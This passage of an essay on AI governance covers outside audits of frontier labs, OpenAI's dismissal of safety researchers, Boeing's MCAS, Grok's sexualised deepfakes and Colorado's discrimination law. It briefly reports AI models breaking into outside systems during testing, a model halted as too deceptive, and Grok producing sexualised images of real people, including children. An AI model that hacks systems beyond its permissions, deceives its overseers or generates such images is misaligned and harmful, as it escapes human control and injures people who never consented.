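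METR got much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted a lot. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could help other companies speed up. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from competitors, but a poor one to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them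 confidential.

An outside evaluator can also help before it reads anything, because a company may find problems while preparing material for it. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. While assembling material for METR, the company came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

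Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

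Anthropic has since answered part of this. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that on 15 October the company announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over what they publish. METR takes no fees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its conclusions in October and November were awkward for a company about to go public, so the friendships don't seem to have silenced it. Gyges is right about authority, however, because METR can say that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from releasing it.

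### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the time of the signing, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According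 to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, who would work inside the company.

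Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the three shared or with whom. Companies need to protect secrets, and a well-meaning employee can mishandle them. But the dismissals damage auditing whatever OpenAI's motives were. Engineers who see a colleague fired after talking to METR, and who don't know what he did wrong, will be careful about what they tell the next evaluator. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that the researchers made this point in their letter and feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending the work of outside auditors.

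The accord would be better with a written rule on what staff may tell an auditor and an independent person to judge alleged breaches, but it provides neither. The three sent their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the kind of body the accord relies on, but by then they no longer worked at the company.

Other evidence about OpenAI is mixed. Basu mentions a New York Times report that executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that AI companies need to look beyond specific rules and laws to their culture. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him and adds that people determined to get around rules will always manage to. But OpenAI also stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it was too deceptive,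 even though stopping was expensive and no law required it.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Sanger (2026), who doubts that the accord is enough, says that Boeing cannot certify its own planes as ready to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does have to approve each new design, but Boeing's employees do much of the certifying, because the agency has long let selected employees of the manufacturer check parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than the FAA's engineers do, and the usual argument for deferring to AI developers is likewise that they know their systems better than regulators do.

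Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made it considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

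The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. The report also cites a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role. Of those who responded, 39% reported what they saw as undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

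Boeing's checkers had legal duties to a public agency that could refuse to certify the plane. The accord's auditors will have no such duties and no such agency behind them, so pressure from the company could affect them at least as easily. Delegation can still work, since manufacturers' employees have checked aircraft for decades while flying became extremely safe. But aviation investigators examine every crash, publish the causes and can usually tell whose part failed, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

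The case also complicates the argument for relying on the state. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Most of the people who died in the two crashes were not American and could not vote for the government that oversees the FAA. When the second plane crashed, China, Ethiopia and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did. Foreign governments could protect passengers because they control their own airspace, but they have no similar control over an attacker who uses an American AI model.

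Shareholders later sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and in 2021 a Delaware court let the case proceed, relying on the Blue Bell decision. The directors' insurers settled for $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing because directors owe their duties to the company, so the victims' families had to bring their own claims. Congress had already changed the system of delegation in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

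### Who should choose the auditor

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. The obvious danger is that companies will prefer lenient auditors, and that auditors will become lenient as a result.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this danger is real. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues left about half of 473 plants under this system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The other plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the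 legal limit, and the plants later polluted less. AI models are much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, which probably makes it easier for an auditor to favor the developer.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a compromise between company-chosen auditors and a government inspectorate. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident. It would then license private regulators that could show they were able to achieve those results. AI companies would have to buy the services of one, but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their work and withdraw the licence of any that let its clients miss the target. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate it.)

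The main improvement of Hadfield and Clark's scheme over the accord is that a public body would decide whether a filter that lets 200 requests through is acceptable. The company would no longer set its own target and judge whether it had met it. Hospitals could lobby the public body, and their staff could vote against the politicians responsible for it. The scheme would do little for foreigners, who can't vote for those politicians, and it could fail in familiar ways. A private regulator with only a handful of developers as clients might go bankrupt if it lost one, so it would have a strong reason to keep them all happy. The government would need enough expertise to notice if this made the regulator too lenient.

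### Flexibility and public promises

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts the lack of licensing as an advantage because companies can change their methods as fast as the technology changes, without waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules, and specialists can find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. It adds that audits would make it easier for courts to distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Sacks argued, more practically, that the accord is far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He has a point, since six competitors signed within weeks of Amodei's September call for outside evaluators inside every frontier company.

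Flexibility also lets companies weaken their promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts how Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, including holding back Mythos. Both can be right, because a company may behave well on the whole and still be free to abandon a promise that outsiders were counting on.

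Ben Buchanan, who helped write a similar set of voluntary pledges for President Biden in 2023, told Sanger that the drafters knew at the time that pledges would not be enough. Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump revoked. Several bills before Congress would turn parts of the accord into legal duties.

Supporters reply that the promises may already be enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that announces an independent audit and never holds one might be doing that. This gives the accord more force than its critics usually allow, but mostly for the parts that are easy to verify. The FTC could prove that a company hired no auditor by 31 December, but would struggle to prove that the company's controls were not "robust". The law on deception also protects buyers who relied on the promise, so it would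 not protect the hospital, which bought nothing.

Cato worries that nobody knows what the government may do to a company that breaks its commitments. The accord lists no penalties, so officials could sue, use export controls again or do nothing, depending on how they feel about the company. Start-ups and smaller developers were not included in the negotiations, although courts may one day treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry.

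## Grok's image editing: harm to people who never used the product

Elon Musk's xAI, which owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok, was among the companies that signed the White House accord. Its best-known failure came around the turn of 2025 to 2026, when Grok produced many sexualised images of real people, mostly women and some of them children, at the request of others and without the consent of those pictured. The accord concentrates on hacking and weapons threats, which were not involved. Some of the people pictured had X accounts, but anyone with a photo of a person could upload it, whether or not that person used X.

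### The feature and its promotion

Grok has an account on X, where users can publicly ask it questions or request pictures, and it replies publicly. People had been using it to undress women in photos since at least May 2025. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

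Musk's picture is an odd case for Ely's theory of virtual representation. As head of the company, he was exposed to the same feature as everyone else, but he chose the picture and published it himself, so the equal treatment did him no harm.

xAI had done little to prevent abuse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She concludes that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The motive is hard to prove, but xAI had a commercial reason not to hurry to fix the problem. X's head of product announced on 6 January that engagement was the highest in the network's history, without mentioning the images.

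### Three million images, more or less

One of the two main estimates of the scale comes from Conger and colleagues at the New York Times. They used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of Grok's images, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It classed about 65% as sexualised, which suggests a total of roughly three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 in total, though with so few in the sample the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The centre has reason to be hostile to Musk, who sued it in 2023 over earlier research,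 but the newspaper's separate count makes its figures hard to dismiss as biased.

The definitions matter more than the sampling. The centre counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so Musk's bikini picture would presumably count. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the centre did not look at the original photos or the requests, or determine who had consented. If only one in ten of the three million images showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

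### What xAI changed

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but the British prime minister's office complained that X had merely made unlawful images "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026). Non-paying users could still use a separate editing button on X and Grok's own app and website.

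On 14 January X announced that nobody would be able to get Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could still make sexual images privately in the app and on the website.

The standalone service changed more slowly, and accounts of it conflict. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, says the company also restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on that service around the time Ofcom's investigation began. But *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June journalists were still finding sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok. By October the company,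 now called SpaceXAI, had also blocked users in Britain from making or viewing pornography with the standalone service.

xAI could evidently have acted earlier. It took two weeks from Musk's post to impose a restriction aimed at the abuse itself, and it needed no scientific breakthrough to do so.

### Blocks in Asia, investigations in Europe

| Authority | First formal step in 2026 | What followed |
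|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| Britain | Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January | No provisional decision as of October |
| California | The attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January | On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop |
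| European Union | The European Commission began investigating X on 26 January | Investigation still open in early December |

The two Asian governments acted first by blocking Grok, and they could easily lift the blocks because Grok is a hosted service. But the blocks could not stop people elsewhere from using Grok to edit photos of the two countries' citizens. A man in Texas could still alter a photo of a woman in Jakarta and post the result publicly.

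Britain and the EU had rules meant to prevent such harm. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before any significant change to its service. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that Ofcom is examining whether X failed to do this before introducing or changing the Grok feature. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle read the three annual reports X has produced under that law and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

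These are process-based rules, and they failed in much the way the accord's audits could. The company decided what its assessment should cover and left out the product that caused the harm. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and she wants the Commission to say so explicitly. This seems a better use of the investigation than a fine alone, which would leave any platform free to keep its next risky feature out of its report.

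Ofcom acted quickly at first but has been slow to finish its investigation. It wrote to X on 5 January, demanded an answer by the 9th and opened a formal investigation on the 12th. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the restrictions of 14 January but kept investigating to find out what had gone wrong. By October it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. Before it can rule against X, it must give the company its provisional reasons and a chance to respond. This process gives X a far better hearing than Anthropic got over Fable 5, but it has taken most of a year.

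Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images within the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover some chatbots that people use on their own. It got the restrictions on that service by talking to the company. As with the White House's request to OpenAI, informal pressure worked quickly, but it gives victims nothing to enforce if the company lifts the restrictions.

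### Leaving X would not have helped

A customer who dislikes a product can usually stop using it, but closing her X account would do little for a woman whose photo Grok had altered. The image would stay up, and she would find it harder to learn about any new ones. She could stop posting photos of herself, but her friends, employer and old school may have posted some too.

Her other remedies come after the harm. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January beneath a sexualised image of herself. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over abuse images that a user had made from pictures of them without their knowledge, and the British member of Parliament Jess Asato sued in June. Such claims are in one respect easier to prove than a hospital's claim after a cyberattack, because Grok's own account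 published many of the images, which shows which model made them. That doesn't help someone whose image a stranger made privately in the app. No court can retrieve every copy, and although xAI could reverse its release decision in an afternoon, that would not undo the harm already done.

Governments on three continents acted within two weeks, although by Ackerman's reasoning these victims should have struggled politically because women are spread throughout society. One reason is that anyone with an account could see the harm happening. Another is that some of the victims were powerful. The Week suggests that an image of the Princess of Wales finally prompted Ofcom to act, and Grok also produced one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. A filter that protects a princess also protects a schoolgirl in Leeds, so the princess was the schoolgirl's virtual representative, in Ely's sense.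 If users had targeted only schoolgirls, governments might have responded more slowly.

### Is it censorship?

Musk said the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". Sarah Rogers, a US State Department official, accused it of considering "a Russia-style X ban" to protect women from bikini images, according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. The government replied that it was fully committed to free speech.

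This is a weak objection to restricting the feature. People can criticise or mock a woman without fabricating a nude picture of her, and "bikini images" is a poor description of a collection that included sexualised images of children. Milder pictures of public figures are a harder case. A picture of a politician in a swimsuit may be a joke about the politician, and a regulator that took down every such picture would suppress satire.

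The objection is much stronger against blocking X itself. Millions of people who had never made such an image would have lost a place to talk about politics, and the victims would have lost a place to complain. The Liberal Democrats still wanted Ofcom to block the whole network while it investigated. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said she would support a block if X was breaking the law and refused to comply. Her condition is the right one, because a regulator doesn't need to block a whole network while the company is willing to switch off the harmful feature.

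British law follows a similar order. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, reports that Ofcom can require specific changes and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but the court may agree only if blocking is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. A judge would therefore have to weigh the interests of X's other users before they lost access.

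Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but not X. The block was broader than the problem, because people also lost a chatbot they used for homework or translation. But the loss lasted two or three weeks, and xAI could have shortened it by restricting one feature sooner. A threat to block a whole service is sometimes the only way to get a company to fix part of it, but if the company delays, its users lose the service.

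### The EU's ban on "nudification" systems

The EU responded with an investigation and a new legal ban. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, did not include the ban. Member states and the European Parliament added it in 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and it began to apply on 2 December.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bars providers, meaning companies that put AI systems on the EU market, from offering a system intended to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. It also bars them from offering a general-purpose system that lacks reasonable safeguards against such material when it is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The second rule is the relevant one for Grok, and it applies to xAI, an American company,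 because the rules cover providers wherever they are based. Deployers, who use systems that others have built, break the law only if they set out to make such material.

The safeguards have to match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, except those that need significant technical modification. This exception favours open-weight developers, who apparently aren't responsible for everything a user could do by retraining the model. It is probably unavoidable, since they no longer control the copies, but it leaves the people in the photos least protected where nobody can withdraw the system.

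The ban also would not cover many of the images Grok produced in January. For adults, it covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, which excludes a realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* gives the fake bikini picture of Busch as an example of what provoked the ban, but the ban would probably allow that picture.

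Within those limits, the EU ban gives outsiders more protection than any of the American arrangements do. A system meant for making intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, which gives that person a veto. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day the ban applied, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

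Enforcement has started badly. UA.News, summarising Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the required regulators fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the existing one. She has a good argument in the case of Grok's account on X, but the ban on the tool itself helps against small undressing apps that belong to no large platform.

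In the joint paper *The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), nine digital rights groups argue that legislators rushed the ban through when the AI Act already provided a proper procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The same law postponed other protections the groups cared about, which helps explain their anger. They also point out that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. A European firm could therefore sell someone in Nairobi a tool that it could not sell in Paris, and the buyer could use it on a neighbour.

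### Did it matter that nobody asked them?

A regulator who weighs harms against benefits would also have intervened. xAI could have blocked sexualised edits of real people and kept the rest of its image editing, which would have prevented a great deal of harm while taking very little away from honest users. For sexualised images of children, intervention is justified without weighing harms against benefits.

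The lack of consultation can't have been the main problem with the release. If xAI had listened to women's organisations and child protection charities for a week and then launched the feature unchanged, hardly anyone would have wanted regulators to defer.

Adding up gains and losses doesn't fully explain what is wrong either. Imagine that ten million users each get a dollar's worth of amusement from altered photos of 100,000 women, and that each woman suffers a loss worth $50. The users gain $10 million and the women lose $5 million, so an outcome-based regulator leaves the feature alone. A large enough increase in the $50 figure would reverse the result, and for many victims $50 is absurdly low. Yet most people would object without seeing any figures, because the users had no right to use the women's likenesses for entertainment. The EU's ban follows this intuition for adults. It forbids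 an explicit image unless the person shown has freely agreed to it, regardless of how much anyone enjoyed it.

So exclusion did matter, specifically each woman's exclusion from the decision about her own picture. Giving her representatives a say at xAI would not have replaced her consent. This reasoning is closer to Stilz's limits of justice than to Ely's concern with who takes part in a collective decision.

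Consulting outsiders would have been more useful as a warning. The abuse had been visible on X for seven months before the surge, and any charity that works with victims of image abuse could have told xAI how people would use an easier tool. Outsiders' advice would have mattered more for the milder pictures, where the harm is smaller and people disagree about it. They might have asked for a setting that stops Grok from editing a person's photos without permission, so that neither the company nor the regulator had to decide which swimsuits were too revealing.

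## Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination: minorities inside the state, companies outside it

In April 2026, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado over a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law's supporters wanted to protect people who have no part in designing or choosing these systems. Its opponents replied that Colorado was imposing its rules on companies and users in other states, who cannot vote in Colorado. Ely's theory gives some support to both arguments.

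### What the 2024 law required

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about Colorado residents in areas such as education, employment, lending, housing, insurance and healthcare. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disadvantages people because of their race, religion, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The protected traits included limited proficiency in English but not dialect.

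If a software company sold a hiring tool to a hotel in Denver, the company was the developer and the hotel was the deployer. Both had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. The developer had to tell the hotel what kinds of data it had trained the tool on, how it had tested for bias and what the tool's limits were. If it discovered that the tool had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell its customers and the state attorney general.

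The hotel had to adopt a risk management policy, assess the tool's impact every year and tell applicants it was using the tool. It had to give rejected applicants its main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. Employers with fewer than fifty staff could usually skip the policy and the assessment.

This was a process-based law. If a company followed the required steps, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise, much as a shareholder must under the business judgment rule. But nobody had to consult the people the tool would be used to evaluate. The impact assessments were exempt from the state's open records law. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. She was still better protected than the hospital is under the White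 House accord, because a public official could demand the assessments.

The applicant is a third party, because the developer's customer is the hotel. She may also belong to a minority that the tool treats worse than other people.

### Prejudice against a dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known studies of such treatment. The researchers paired posts written in African American English with versions in standard American English that meant the same thing. They showed the texts to five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4, and asked what the writers were like, without ever mentioning race.

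The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence about the defendant, they convicted speakers of the dialect 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1%. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of the dialect and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

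No court decides cases this way, but the first gap amounts to about one extra conviction in every fifteen trials, explained only by dialect. Yet when Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models gave only favourable descriptions, such as "brilliant". Training with human feedback had apparently taught the models to avoid open racism without removing the covert kind. A developer that tested only for open racism would therefore have judged these models fair.

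Those models are now old, but *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises later research that found bias at several stages of training. The filters developers use to clean training data disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, or at most about one in 550. Katyal compared this sort of missing representation to a group having no seats in parliament.

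The same paper cites work on reward models, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns what people prefer. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with text in the dialect, and often favoured mainstream English. These findings are good evidence that some likely causes of the bias outlasted GPT-4, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a hiring tool built on a 2026 model. They also suggest that the model's developer is better placed than the hotel to fix the bias, because the hotel has no control over the filters or the reward model.

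### Delay, a lawsuit and a replacement

Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it, and within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. Legislators could not agree on the changes, so in August 2025 they only postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) reached the federal court in Denver on 9 April, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, which the court made an order three days later. According to National Law Review's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it through both chambers by 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez, who sponsored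 both laws, told CBS News (2026) that in 2024 he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

The 2024 law therefore never took effect. *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and requires much less.

| | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No, but other discrimination laws still apply |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
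| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons | Plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The replacement law usefully confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault. A developer generally cannot use a contract to make a deployer pay the developer's share. The law also protects people from other states who apply for opportunities in Colorado. But legislators gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, enough to fund two-fifths of one position.

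Losing the impact assessments matters most for covert bias, because individual explanations rarely reveal it. Suppose 100 people who write in a dialect apply to the hotel, and the tool accepts 30 of them when an unbiased one would have accepted 40. The 70 people it rejects receive a letter explaining that the tool scored their communication skills. An unbiased tool would have rejected 60 of them anyway, and none of the 70 can tell whether she is one of the other ten. Finding the pattern requires comparing many applications, as Hofmann and colleagues did, and the replacement doesn't require anyone to do that.

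Enforcement may also start late. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the attorney general was taking comments on draft rules until 26 October. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) shows that the April order also covers the replacement law. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling.

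If the rules became final on 1 January and the judge took three months to rule on xAI's request, companies could ignore the new law until mid-May without risking later action by the attorney general. By mid-November the court had not ruled on any of xAI's constitutional claims. Applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws in the meantime.

### Makers of general-purpose models

The 2024 law had no separate category for general-purpose models. xAI argued that Grok was a high-risk system because recruiters can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers to process applications. xAI had a reason to read the law broadly, since it could challenge the law only if the law applied to it.

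The law could also be read more narrowly, because a developer's duty of care extended only to "intended and contracted uses" and the law exempted chatbots that only gave information under a policy against harmful content. xAI's consumer terms forbade using Grok for automated decisions about jobs or loans, but its business terms did not expressly forbid this. The law therefore probably applied to the business version, but its application to the consumer chatbot was doubtful.

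The replacement is clearer about which developers it covers. A developer owes information to a deployer only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed its system for such decisions. If another company builds a general-purpose model into a hiring tool without the model developer's knowledge, the law does not cover the developer. This is fair to a company that cannot track every use of its product, but it also rewards companies for not asking how their products are used. If dialect prejudice enters through the general-purpose model's training, the law may not cover the company best able to remove it.

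Neither law allowed Colorado to delay or block a release. At most, the state was setting conditions on models sold for a particular purpose.

### Companies with no vote in Colorado

xAI has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado. It pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also based in California, so Colorado's legislators were regulating an industry whose largest companies were somebody else's constituents. NetChoice, a technology trade group, praised the lawsuit and called the law "state overreach".

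The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce too much on their own. Part of the reason, as Stone explained in *Barnwell*, is that legislators feel little pressure to spare people outside their state.

xAI made two arguments of this kind. It argued first that Colorado was regulating conduct that took place entirely elsewhere. A Colorado resident might visit a clinic in another state, for instance, and the clinic might use Grok, which xAI developed in California, to help decide on her treatment. Its second argument was that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded any local benefit. xAI claimed that it would have to change Grok for the whole country, while Colorado's legislators had cited no evidence that AI systems discriminate.

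*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the first argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in other states would pay most of the cost of changing the pens. The US Supreme Court still upheld the dismissal of the farmers' case. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has large practical effects elsewhere.

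xAI relied on a footnote in *Ross* about laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. But xAI also told the court, to show that the law applied to it, that it does business in Colorado and has many registered users there. The travelling patient is its best example, and a court could deal with her by refusing to apply the law to decisions made elsewhere, leaving the rest of it in force.

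The second argument is still available. The justices voted five to four to stop the farmers from pursuing a similar claim, and the five did not fully agree on why. Some thought judges have no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against money, while others thought the farmers had not shown a large enough burden on interstate commerce. xAI could try to show a larger burden. Its complaint about missing evidence is weaker, at least by Stone's standard in *Carolene Products*, which doesn't require legislators to cite evidence.

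Ely's idea of virtual representation also counts against xAI. Unlike Maryland's tax on the Bank of the United States, the 2024 law put heavy obligations on local hotels, banks and landlords. These businesses had good reason to resist overly expensive rules, and their resistance helped developers in California. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups also objected in 2024. When the attorney general consulted on rules for the law's replacement, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked him to reconsider, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

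The opponents of the 2024 law got a delay, a promise not to enforce it and then its repeal, all before any judge had ruled on their arguments. Companies that can achieve this are effectively represented in Colorado, even if they have no votes there.

The argument is stronger for small developers. If complying with one state's rules cost $50,000 a year, complying with different rules in all fifty states would cost $2.5 million, which xAI could easily afford but a start-up in Ohio could not. Voters in Colorado have no particular reason to consider what compliance costs in the other forty-nine states. Users elsewhere have a similar complaint if a developer changes its model for everybody to satisfy one state, although the developer could often change only the product it sells to employers.

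### Washington against the states

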